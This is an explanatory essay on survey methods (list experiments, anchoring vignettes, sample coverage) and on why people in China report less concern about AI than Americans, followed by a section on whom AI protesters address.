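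A list experiment lets people give a sensitive opinion without stating it. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people think that the government should stop companies from building more powerful AI. The pollster divides 2,000 people at random into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, for example about being a sports fan, and each person reports only *how many* of them they agree with. The average is 1.40. The second group sees the same three statements and the one about stopping AI, and its average is 1.75. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, the extra statement explains the difference:

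1.75 − 1.40 = 0.35.

About 35% of people therefore agree with it. If only 20% agree when the pollster asks directly, about 15% of the public seem to be hiding their view.

A count of two doesn't reveal what a particular person thinks, but a count of four does, because it means the person agreed with everything on the list. Researchers therefore try to pick harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them.

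This protection has a price in precision. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 percentage points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points. A list experiment of this size could detect concealment by a quarter of the population but would probably miss it if only one person in 20 was hiding something.

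### Hidden opposition to the Communist Party

The best-known recent use of list experiments in China is about politics. For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in June and November 2020, with quotas to match the 2010 census in age, gender, income and province. They first asked about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and its leadership directly, then put the same statements into list experiments.

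| Statement | Agree when asked directly, June 2020 (%) | Agree in the list experiments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94 | 65–70 |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 91 | about 65 |
| China's system of government is the best I can think of | 86 | just over 50 |

The paper gives the average overstatement of support as 28.5 percentage points in one place and 25.5 in another. Either way, roughly a quarter of respondents seem to have expressed support they did not feel. Carter and colleagues think the true figure may be higher, because some people would worry about online surveillance even in a list experiment. In the list format, nearly 40% agreed that fear of the consequences kept them from protesting, whereas only 8% of those who had said directly that they would not protest gave fear as the reason.

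Other researchers have found much less concealment. An earlier list experiment, in the Chinese part of the 2012–13 World Values Survey, found little or none, although Carter and colleagues argue that its statements were too easy to check and gave respondents too little protection. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, found that people overstated their trust in the government by 5 to 14 points, but that a majority did trust the central government. Across 21 studies of authoritarian countries, the average overstatement of support was 14 points. Shen and Truex (2021), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, called the evidence for preference falsification under authoritarian rule limited, and noted that a list experiment in Russia had found that most of Vladimir Putin's support was genuine.

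Much of the disagreement is about degree. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025), a review of the field, concludes that surveys almost certainly inflate support for the Party but that the support is still broad. It also points out that no one has yet combined a valid technique for sensitive questions with a good nationally representative sample.

### Is fear of AI worth hiding?

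List experiments look for views that people do not state when asked directly, but nobody seems to have published one on fear of AI in China. The argument that respondents hide this fear therefore depends on how closely it resembles opposition to the Party.

China's leaders have made AI a national priority, and in July 2024 a Party meeting named it among eight technologies critical to the country's modernisation. A respondent might therefore feel that calling AI dangerous amounts to criticising the government. Even people who aren't afraid of anyone may adjust their answers. Truex quotes the scholar Yasheng Huang's warning that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey like a school exam and try to guess the "standard" answer. If they think the standard answer is that AI is good for China, they will sound more optimistic than they are.

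China's official line on AI includes warnings as well as enthusiasm. The government publishes safety frameworks and regulates chatbots, and in 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. A respondent looking for the approved answer would probably say that AI is beneficial and that the state should control it. The students surveyed in 2024 said almost exactly that, with 80% expecting more good than harm and 85% wanting regulation. They may have held these views themselves or given the answers they thought the government wanted.

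The students' worry about surveillance is harder to explain as caution. They answered on platforms open only to members of their university and were paid through their WeChat accounts, so they had some reason to think they could be identified. Yet they chose surveillance, a risk closely associated with the Chinese state, more often than any other. The question didn't specify whose surveillance, and some students may have had companies or foreign governments in mind. Even so, respondents who were afraid to say anything critical would probably have chosen something safer, such as misinformation.

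People who find a question uncomfortable can also skip it. Truex and Shen estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens are not comfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys, which is unusual among authoritarian countries. But in the nine-country survey, only about 5% of Chinese respondents gave no rating for the statement on existential threats from AI, compared with 11% of Americans. This is only weak evidence that they answered frankly, because younger Chinese people, who are the most likely to join online panels, rarely skip even political questions.

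Taiwan offers a rough comparison, since respondents there also answered in Chinese but do not live under the Communist Party. They scored 5.33 on existential threat, well above the mainland's 4.89 and not far below the American figure. The gap could arise because people on the mainland hid their views, or because news coverage differs, or because people expect different things from their governments on AI.

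Fear of AI is probably less sensitive than opposition to Xi Jinping, but much depends on the question. Few people would be afraid to say that AI might take their job. Saying that the state's own use of AI is dangerous, or that the government is wrong to promote the technology, comes much closer to political criticism. In a list experiment in Beijing, people censored themselves mainly on fundamental political issues and were more open about economic ones.

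If fear of AI were as sensitive in China as opinion of the Party, 28.5 percentage points of Chinese optimism might be insincere. The share of people in China who told the Melbourne and KPMG researchers that AI's benefits outweighed its risks would then fall from 69% to 40.5%, still above the American 35%. The same adjustment would close the gap in the GlobeScan survey, where the share of young Chinese people who thought the dangers of AI very serious would rise from 13% to 41.5%, about the same as the 40% among young Americans.

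In the nine-country survey, the gap on existential threat was 0.70 points on a 7-point scale. If 28.5% of Chinese respondents were hiding their fear, each would have to understate it by about 2.5 points to account for the whole gap. Someone who privately agreed fairly strongly, at 6, would have to answer 3 or 4. A few people may well do that, but it seems unlikely that more than a quarter of respondents would on a question that does not mention the government.

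### When the same answer means different things

Two people can answer honestly and still use a scale differently. One may use "very worried" to mean passing unease, and the other to mean worry that keeps them awake at night. If people in different countries use the scale differently, the average answers will differ even when people feel the same.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed a remedy called anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. These are short stories about invented people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Since everyone reads the same stories, differences in the ratings show how respondents use the scale.

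Their main political example compared China with Mexico. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then rated how much say fictional characters had. One character, Alison, lacks clean drinking water and supports an opposition candidate who is about to win on a promise to fix the problem. Another, Imelda, has the same problem and is collecting signatures for a petition. In the self-ratings, citizens had more political influence in China than in Mexico, but the correction reversed the order. According to *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a Harvard blog post on the method, this was because the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as having a say.

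The corrected order is much easier to believe, since Mexicans could vote their government out. King and colleagues also checked the method against measured eyesight. People in China rated their eyesight higher than people in Slovakia rated theirs, but an eye-chart test showed the opposite, and the vignettes gave the same order as the eye chart. The samples were not large. *mexchn*, a published version of the political data, has valid answers from 371 people in China and 551 in Mexico. These samples are still enough to show that a ranking can reverse when researchers allow for how people use the scale.

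To apply this to AI, a pollster could ask one American and one Chinese respondent to rate how worried they are about AI from 1 to 7, and then to do the same for two fictional characters. Ana sometimes worries about AI scams, and Ben thinks every day that AI may wipe out humanity.

| | Own worry | Ana's worry | Ben's worry | Own position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American respondent | 5 | 3 | 7 | Between Ana and Ben |
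| Chinese respondent | 4 | 2 | 4 | Level with Ben |

The American gave the higher number, but the Chinese respondent is more worried, because a 4 on that person's scale means being as worried as Ben. A survey without vignettes would understate Chinese fear if many people in China rated the characters this way, and overstate it if they used high numbers more freely than Americans.

The method assumes that respondents judge themselves by the same standard as the characters, and that people in both countries understand the stories in the same way. The second assumption could fail, since people differ in what they take "AI" to mean. Vignettes also don't correct for concealment and may make the problem worse. A man who hides his own fear has no reason to hide Ben's, so the correction would make him look even calmer than his raw answer did.

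No published study appears to have used anchoring vignettes to compare fear of AI in China and the United States. Jungherr and colleagues ran a statistical test of whether the same score meant the same thing in their nine countries, but reported it only for the questions on military AI. The averages were not strictly comparable when those questions were treated as a single scale. The questions only just passed when lethal and non-lethal uses were separated, and Jungherr and colleagues advised treating the national averages as approximate. The same caution seems sensible for their figures on existential threat, where the difference between China and Italy is far too small to be meaningful.

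### Who is missing from the samples

Even when respondents understand the scale and answer frankly, their answers represent only people like them. The students came from two elite universities, and the pause poll reached mostly people who already knew about large AI models. The Academy of Social Sciences surveyed internet users in 20 cities, chosen to represent 287 cities with a combined population of 560 million. Its sample left out the countryside and smaller towns, where hundreds of millions of people live.

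The nine-country survey was meant to represent internet users rather than all adults. Ipsos set quotas for age, gender and region, and monitored education, but loosened the quotas slightly in China and Taiwan to finish on time. Online samples in China skew urban and educated, and according to Truex they also tend to be young and often contain too many Party members. Some respondents take surveys almost as a job and rush through the questions for the money, and bots are a growing problem.

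Weighting can only partly repair such samples. Suppose villagers make up 36% of adults but only 6% of a sample of 1,000. The pollster can count each of the 60 villagers six times, which gives rural China its proper share of the result. But the estimate of rural opinion still comes from 60 people, with a margin of error of almost 13 points, and they are probably the villagers who spend most time online. Weighting can't represent a group that is missing altogether. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs, two minorities under especially heavy state control.

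It isn't clear which way the urban tilt biases the figures on AI. City residents without a degree were slightly more afraid than graduates that AI would take their jobs, so a panel with too many graduates may understate that fear. But the panel may also have too many young people, who were more afraid of losing their jobs than older people, and this would overstate it. Villagers may have had less contact with AI and formed weaker opinions about it, or they may know it mainly from news about fraud.

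Foreign researchers once had better ways to measure public opinion in China. In the 2000s, Chinese and Western universities jointly ran large face-to-face surveys, using satellite positioning to find households that official registers missed, including migrant workers' households. These projects were expensive and needed substantial support from the Chinese government. Over the past decade such collaboration has become harder, and more scholars have turned to small online surveys. Chinese institutions can still run large national surveys, such as the 10,294 interviews behind *Beyond Risk Reduction*, but outsiders depend on what those institutions choose to ask and publish.

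These problems could also add up. If the Melbourne sample missed 30% of Chinese adults, and none of them thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and concealment among the rest were as high as Carter and colleagues found for politics, only about 28% of the country would really think the benefits were greater, compared with 35% of Americans. This assumes the worst case for both problems, and the real distortion is almost certainly smaller. A nationally representative survey in both countries, with a list experiment and a few vignettes about AI, would give a much better estimate of its size.

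## Why stated concern is lower in China

People in China seem less worried about AI than Americans, even after generous allowances for respondents' caution and skewed samples. Journalists and researchers have offered several explanations, most of them plausible for China. A harder test is whether the same explanations work elsewhere. If low incomes make people hopeful about AI, people in wealthy Singapore should be pessimistic. If state control of the news explains the difference, people in South Korea and Japan, where the press is freer, should be about as worried as Americans.

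### Income and growth

People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to get things they lack, such as quick medical advice, while people in rich countries may see it as a threat to things they already have. Economics Observatory, a British site that explains economic research to the public, compared Ipsos polling with income per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country below about $36,000, roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. China is below that level, and the most cautious countries, including the United States, Switzerland and Norway, are above it. The site also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which those in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic effects.

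One possible reason is that generative AI mostly does office work, which is more common in rich countries. It does not immediately threaten manual jobs such as bricklaying. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that about 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require physical presence or manual skill, compared with 47% of Americans.

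Income alone does not explain low concern about AI in several Asian countries. Singapore is rich and optimistic, South Korea was the least concerned country in Pew's 2025 survey, and young Japanese were among the least worried in GlobeScan's. India fits the income explanation better, although *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, an eight-country survey published in 2020, warned that respondents in Indian online panels are especially prone to giving socially desirable answers.

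Fast growth within living memory better explains attitudes in South Korea and Singapore. Both countries went from poor to rich in about one lifetime, and China has gone through much of the same change. The technology writer Afra Wang describes a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying above her apartment. Someone with that experience may well expect new technology to keep improving life.

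*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) provides some indirect support. The study analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, not including China. The belief that science and technology make the world better was the best predictor of thinking AI is good for humanity, of all the characteristics examined, and was among the leading predictors in every country studied. Growth could produce that belief, but the study did not test whether it does.

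Japan and Nigeria fit the growth explanation poorly. Japan's economy has grown slowly for three decades, and Nigerian incomes have stagnated for about ten years, yet Nigerians were the most optimistic public in Public First's survey. Italy is rich and has grown little, so both explanations predict high concern. Pew found high concern there, but in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Italians were the least inclined to see unchecked AI as an existential threat.

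### Useful technology in daily life

Another common explanation is that people in China find AI services interesting and useful, while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, gave this explanation in a 2026 New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *Where are China's AI doomers?* Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, and robots make deliveries in hotels. Medical chatbots help people avoid hospital queues, and shopping apps have assistants that help choose between pairs of shoes. Most of the leading models are free to use.

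The countries that use AI most are generally not the least worried about it, which is evidence against the idea that use reduces worry. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) found that the share of people using AI rises with income per person, and rich countries tend to be more worried. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared each country's use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with its population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the level expected from its population and Canada's was 2.9 times, but Canadians are among the more pessimistic publics. Use was only 0.27 times the expected level in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria, and people in both countries are hopeful. One company's product is an imperfect guide to all AI use, but both studies show the same pattern.

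Using AI could still make individuals more positive about it. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 934 Chinese adults for *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* and found that frequent users of generative AI trusted it more. This can be true within each country while the pattern across countries is the reverse.

| | Share who use AI | Favourable among users | Favourable among non-users | Favourable overall |
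|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented country A | 60% | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Invented country B | 20% | 80% | 60% | 64% |

In both countries, AI users are 20 points more favourable towards AI than non-users, yet the country with fewer users is twice as favourable overall. Daily experience with AI may explain part of China's optimism, but it can't explain why Canadians and Singaporeans, who both use AI heavily, feel so differently about it.

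### State messaging and trust in government

China's government has promoted AI for years. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* describes AI as a strategic priority and a point of national pride for the Communist Party. In August 2025 the government published its "AI+" plan, which aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi Jinping has told the industry to put practical uses first. According to the New York Times, censors have removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. China also bans independent trade unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West.

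Chinese state media now also publicise the public's optimism about AI. In September 2026 the state news agency Xinhua published *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?*, which cited the finding that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. It suggested that the reasons might be practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. People who have seen such articles know which answer the state prefers, and this could affect what they say in later polls.

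Some people find the government's control over AI reassuring. Chinese parents told the New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. International results fit this explanation fairly well. People in India, Indonesia, Israel and Singapore have high trust in their own governments to regulate AI and relatively favourable views of the technology, whereas Greeks have little trust and a lot of concern. But people who already like AI may instead find it easier to trust whoever regulates it.

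Distrust can also make AI attractive. Flanders and Nungsari distinguish between people who welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it (the "stewardship" route) and those who welcome it because they distrust the people it might replace (the "substitution" route). For example, a Nigerian who expects officials to ask for bribes may prefer to deal with a machine. The World Values Survey did not include the questions needed to tell which route matters more.

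Concern can be low without Chinese-style control of the news, as it is in India, Japan and South Korea. Such control may still lower concern further in China. Taiwan's higher score on existential threat is consistent with that, though Taiwan differs from the mainland in many other ways.

### What company leaders say, and what the media leave out

Some of the most alarming predictions about AI have come from the heads of companies that sell it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. People may take such warnings seriously because they seem to go against the speaker's commercial interest.

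Chinese executives talk more about applications, though they don't ignore the risks entirely. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, has supported giving the state a share of what robots produce. Staff of several Chinese AI companies also worked on the World Internet Conference report that warned about superintelligence, but specialist reports reach far fewer people than television interviews.

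American executives have a worldwide audience, which weakens this explanation. Many people in India, Nigeria and Singapore read English-language news, yet they have not become as worried as Americans. In the United States, concern jumped in 2023, when the extinction statement appeared, but has barely risen since, despite further warnings. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* also reports a study by the media-monitoring firm Carma of 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 2025, which found that chief executives were the most visible commentators on AI and the most consistently positive. People might still remember a few frightening remarks longer than many cheerful ones, which a measure of average tone would not show.

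People in China may also hear less about catastrophe. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found that the usual Chinese term for existential risk, *shengcun fengxian*, appears mostly in translations or summaries of foreign work. He also checked the 2024 contents of six leading Chinese foreign affairs journals and found few articles on global crises of any kind. One special issue ended with an essay on global threats that covered climate change, terrorism, crime, pandemics and refugees.

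These journals have a small, specialist readership, and a writer can discuss the danger without using that term. Chinese officials know about AI risks. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found substantial common ground. Ordinary people have heard something too, since Chinese respondents in the nine-country survey agreed with the statement about existential threats more than with any other risk statement. Limited coverage could explain why they agreed less strongly than Americans, but Italians, whose press has no comparable limits, agreed about as weakly.

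### Chinese and Western discussion compared

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 news articles about AI from 12 newspapers and news sites in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the moral of each story and judged whether its tone was negative. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions. Words such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation" were more typical of the North American morals, while "progress" and "cooperation" were more typical elsewhere.

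Piper and Pearman argue that North American news is negative in general, so its treatment of AI is less distinctive than it looks. In 4,000 comparison articles that were not mainly about AI, about 41% were negative in North America, compared with 15 to 25% elsewhere. When they adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points. However, the prompts they published are about how each story portrays AI, rather than its overall tone. If the models followed those prompts, the comparison is weak evidence about North American news in general, and the adjustment may have removed part of the difference it was meant to explain.

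The sample is also weak evidence of what most people in China read. Every article was in English, and the Chinese ones came from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, and China Daily, a state newspaper aimed largely at foreigners. The Indian result is more useful, because India's commercial press is not run by a one-party state and still covered AI about as positively as the Chinese papers did.

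A 2019 paper by Curran, Sun and Hong found a similar contrast in coverage of the matches in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Chinese media presented the program as non-threatening more often than American media did, according to the paper's summary in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Evidence from social media is more mixed. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed about one million posts from Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo between 2017 and 2023, using software that sorts posts into topics and measures which words tend to appear together. Chinese users generally expressed positive emotions and often treated chatbots and voice assistants as entertainment. American users were more ambivalent and cared more about what the products could do. Most of that period came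 before ChatGPT, and few people associate products like smart speakers with human extinction.

Attitudes toward AI also differ between platforms inside China. *Public emotions on Internet* (2023) found that more than half of the posts on Weibo and the video site Bilibili were positive on every AI topic it examined, while users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were hostile. A researcher could therefore find either enthusiasm or hostility depending on which app they studied.

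### Signs of worry in China

Jobs are the most visible worry. Semafor reported that taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against robotaxis by repeatedly ordering and cancelling rides, which paralysed the service. According to ChinaTalk, the Tencent Research Institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users in September 2025, and nearly 80% feared that AI would devalue their professional skills. Younger respondents were more anxious about work. In another survey, reported by the People's Daily, about 72% of young people were worried about finding good jobs and the effect of AI. That question combined two worries, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly about a weak labour market.

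Other figures suggest that the fear has eased. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, cites Chinese survey results in which concern about AI replacing jobs fell from 60.5% to 39.4% in 2025. The most common worry, at 45.8%, was that people would lose their own abilities by relying too much on AI. Wei, a former correspondent for state television, attributes the gap between young Chinese and young Americans to different job prospects. But youth unemployment in China is close to 17%, so job prospects can hardly be the only reason for young Chinese people's optimism.

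Deepfakes also provoke strong reactions. Lai and colleagues collected 595,403 Weibo posts from January 2023 to September 2024 and used language models to identify 152,485 about AI's effects on society. About 13% of these discussed misinformation and deepfakes, and 83% of that group were negative, compared with 62% of posts about long-term and existential risk. On a sample of 200 posts, the model's tone labels matched those of human coders 80% of the time. After adjusting for shifts in topic, the researchers found no clear change in tone over the period. Censors remove some Weibo posts, so the real mood may have been more negative than the remaining posts suggest.

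Some American complaints about AI are rare in China. ChinaTalk found little online discussion of data centres' water use or effects on their neighbours, partly because China is building far fewer data centres than the United States. In Guizhou, a province with many data centres, residents told a visiting student that the buildings had almost no effect on ordinary people.

Official language has become more cautious as well. At a meeting of Party leaders in early 2026, Xi Jinping warned that AI must not "spiral out of control". In January the state news agency said the government would publish a plan for AI's effects on employment. ChinaTalk noted that state-affiliated media had once mocked opponents of automation but increasingly treated their fears as a legitimate problem. The state's message is now roughly that AI is necessary and the government will keep it under control.

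### The "last bus"

Zilan Qian argues in the magazine Asterisk (2026) that much of what foreigners call Chinese enthusiasm for AI may be fear. Her argument starts with the reform of state companies in the 1990s. Many of them lost money when exposed to competition, and in 1997 the government decided to keep the strategic ones and let the rest merge, restructure or collapse. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million people had lost jobs in the state sector. The north-east suffered most. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs.

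Workers who lost their jobs lost much more than wages, because their work unit, or *danwei*, had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and schools, and had even arranged dates. The government set up retraining centres and living allowances, but the money was often too little or never arrived. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. With some people getting rich so quickly, it was easy to conclude that anyone left behind had been lazy or unskilled. Officials and many scholars described the changes as inevitable, which left individuals no choice but to adapt.

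The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality. People believe that each opportunity may be the last and that anyone who misses it will be left behind for good. Qian thinks that this attitude spread from the north-east to the rest of the country and that people applied it to one skill after another. Around 2000 the skill was English, and in the late 2010s it was coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw on their phones, despite government warnings about its security risks.

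Qian concludes from this that the usual polls cannot separate enthusiasm from fear of being left behind. A person may call AI beneficial for the same reason they would call English beneficial, because it seems necessary for the future. They may also think AI is good for the nation but bad for themselves, much as some economists still describe the layoffs as painful but necessary. Qian cites one result in which 95% of people were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, and that one person can feel both enthusiasm and fear.

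The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* similarly found that the public broadly welcomed AI, with some fear of becoming obsolete. But several results fit Qian's argument less well. Fewer than half of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI made them nervous. In the nine-country survey, Chinese respondents also agreed less than Americans that AI would cause widespread job losses. Neither result is decisive, because someone can fear falling behind without expecting mass unemployment. Retirees, who had no jobs to lose, also queued for OpenClaw, though they may have remembered how hard life became for people who couldn't pay by phone.

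The history of layoffs cannot be the whole cause either, because the American Midwest and Germany's Ruhr also lost heavy industry, and Americans did not rush to install AI. Qian argues that Americans believe they can still steer or stop a new technology, whereas Chinese workers in the 1990s had no such option, so a sense of powerlessness matters more than the layoffs.

### How to separate enthusiasm from fear

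A pollster could ask people whether they would give up AI if everyone else kept it, and then whether they would want everyone to give it up together.

| | Would give it up alone | Would like everyone to give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | No | No |
| Person afraid of being left behind | No | Yes |
| Opponent | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary questions about use or acceptance correspond to the middle column, where the enthusiast and the frightened person give the same answer. Their answers differ in the last column. Asking for amounts of money would make the answers more precise. Suppose a designer would want 500 yuan a month to be the only one who stops using AI, but would pay 200 yuan a month for all designers to stop. The 500 yuan includes the cost of losing clients to rivals who still use AI. If those rivals stopped too, the designer would rather do without it.

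Questions about a pause in AI development come closest to this test so far. More of the elite students surveyed in 2024 opposed a pause than supported one, which suggests that most did not privately want the race to end. But these students were well placed to win it, and some may have imagined China pausing while other countries continued.

Comparisons within China would also help. If Qian is right, using AI eagerly while wishing everyone would stop should be more common among people with insecure jobs than among civil servants, whose posts are nearly impossible to lose. If memories of the layoffs still matter directly, this combination should also be more common in families from the north-east than in similar families from the Pearl River Delta. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

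### Why the evidence is correlational

All of the evidence so far compares people or countries as they are. Nobody has changed one of the proposed causes and watched whether concern changed with it. In the simplest model, the gap between China and the United States is a sum,

gap = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅,

where each d is the difference between the countries in one factor, such as income or trust in government, and each b is the effect of that factor on opinion. Even with perfect measurements of the gap and all five differences, countless combinations of effects would give the same total. Adding 30 more countries helps less than it might seem to, because the factors tend to occur together. A fast-growing country may also have a popular government and many new digital services.

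Public attitudes can also influence the conditions that seem to explain them. Companies may run robotaxis in Wuhan because they expect little resistance there, and newspapers may print frightening stories about AI because their readers already fear it. Governments probably find it easier to promote a technology that people like.

Because robotaxis arrive in different Chinese cities at different times, researchers could get better evidence by surveying residents before and after the taxis arrive and comparing them with people in similar cities still waiting for the service. If worry fell only where the taxis had arrived, daily experience would be a much stronger explanation. Researchers could also give randomly chosen readers in China and the United States the same article about catastrophic risk and measure how much their views changed. This would show only the effect of one article, though,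 while people in the two countries have spent years reading different news.

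## Why critics of AI mostly address companies in their own country

Nobody seems to have counted which companies critics of AI address. A proper count would cover news stories, open letters, protests and comments sent to governments, in several countries and languages. Without one, protests are the best evidence, because organisers usually announce where people should gather.

### Whom protesters have addressed

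PauseAI, a campaign group that wants frontier AI development to stop until developers know how to make it safe, listed 15 protests between May 2023 and February 2024. Four entries name a company (OpenAI in San Francisco twice, Microsoft in Brussels and Google DeepMind in London), and no entry names a Chinese one. Most of the others give only a place, and some of the places, such as Parliament Square in London and the United Nations building in New York, suggest that the protesters were addressing governments.

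The London march of 28 February 2026 is a partial exception, because it targeted American or American-owned companies, though ones with offices in the city. According to PauseAI (2026), which organised it with a new group, Pull the Plug, and others, more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives a similar estimate and adds that the marchers also stopped at Google DeepMind's headquarters.

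Critics may be addressing companies within their reach rather than companies in their own country. In the West, those companies are usually American. The taxi drivers who disrupted a robotaxi service in Wuhan, China, were also protesting against something in their own city. These are only a few cases, however. PauseAI is one network, and lists of protests don't include people who write privately to Chinese developers.

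Campaigners have also tried to address many governments at once. PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil and Norway, before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Protesters in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo joined protests over the French summit in February 2025.

France would be a good place to test how much a company's nationality matters, because it has its own AI developer, Mistral, which is much smaller than OpenAI. If French critics mostly addressed Mistral, they would be choosing it because it is French, whereas a focus on OpenAI would suggest that a company's size and the strength of its models matter more.

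### Why people choose targets close to home

The simplest explanation is that people address those they can influence. Voters can vote out their own politicians, who can regulate companies at home. Most American voters want new regulations and think that the Trump administration and Congress don't take AI risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

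Pollsters also focus on their own country. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% of Americans surveyed said AI companies in the United States should slow down, and 30% said they should stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. In a Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. None of the reported answers was a foreign or international body. These polls cannot show whether Americans would rather confront an American company than a Chinese one.

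Lawsuits and boycotts depend less on a company's nationality than on where it does business. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who spoke at the London march, won a class action against Apple in Britain in 2025 over its App Store prices. A British subscriber to ChatGPT can cancel as easily as an American one. Someone who runs a downloaded Chinese model has no subscription to cancel, and the model's developer may have no office nearby. ByteDance, which builds AI models, does have London offices through TikTok, but the march did not stop at them.

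People who fear a catastrophe also have good reason to start with the companies closest to causing one, which for now are mostly American. The leaders of those companies have made public statements that critics can cite when pressing them to act. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has said he would support a pause in principle. PauseAI told marchers that the other two "should only need a bit more pressure". Chinese executives talk more about applications, so protesters have fewer such statements to cite.

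Most Americans, though, do not think their country leads. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Of these, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. AI chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to say China was ahead, at 36% each.

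At least a third of Americans told Pew that China was more advanced in AI. They would want to start with Chinese companies if people chose whom to address by which country they thought was ahead, but Pew did not ask about that. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that China was ahead (43% against 30%), yet in other polls they are also more likely to want limits at home. Evidently, people can believe that China leads and still support restraint in their own country. Some respondents may also have taken "more advanced" to refer to factory robots and delivery drones rather than the most capable models. Campaigners who follow AI closely are more likely to know how the models compare, so the American lead explains their choices better than it explains public opinion.

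News habits probably contribute too. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) that foreign events are more likely to become news if they involve powerful countries or places culturally close to the audience. China is powerful, but its companies and officials mostly publish in Chinese, and few Western readers could name the head of a Chinese AI company. Editors also look for a local angle, so a story about a new Chinese model may become one about American jobs or America's lead in AI.

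Many protesters do not closely follow even the English-language news on AI. In the week of the London march, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon dominated the headlines, but the protesters Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it. They talked more about data centres, water use and AI companies copying artists' work. People who object to a data centre usually have a particular building in mind, and campaigners held several demonstrations against British data centres that weekend. News of protests sometimes crosses borders, though, and *One year of PauseAI UK* lists the Wall Street Journal among the newspapers that covered the march.

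Some people also feel a special responsibility for what their own country does. Noam Chomsky, the American linguist and critic of US foreign policy, used to give two reasons for concentrating on violence by his own government. It was responsible for the larger share of the violence, and he could do something about it. An American who worries about AI could give much the same reasons. This feeling of responsibility is hard to separate from influence, because people mostly feel responsible for things they can affect. The London march is weak evidence that responsibility motivates critics, since British people are hardly responsible for OpenAI. But PauseAI also criticised the British government for having passed no new AI law.

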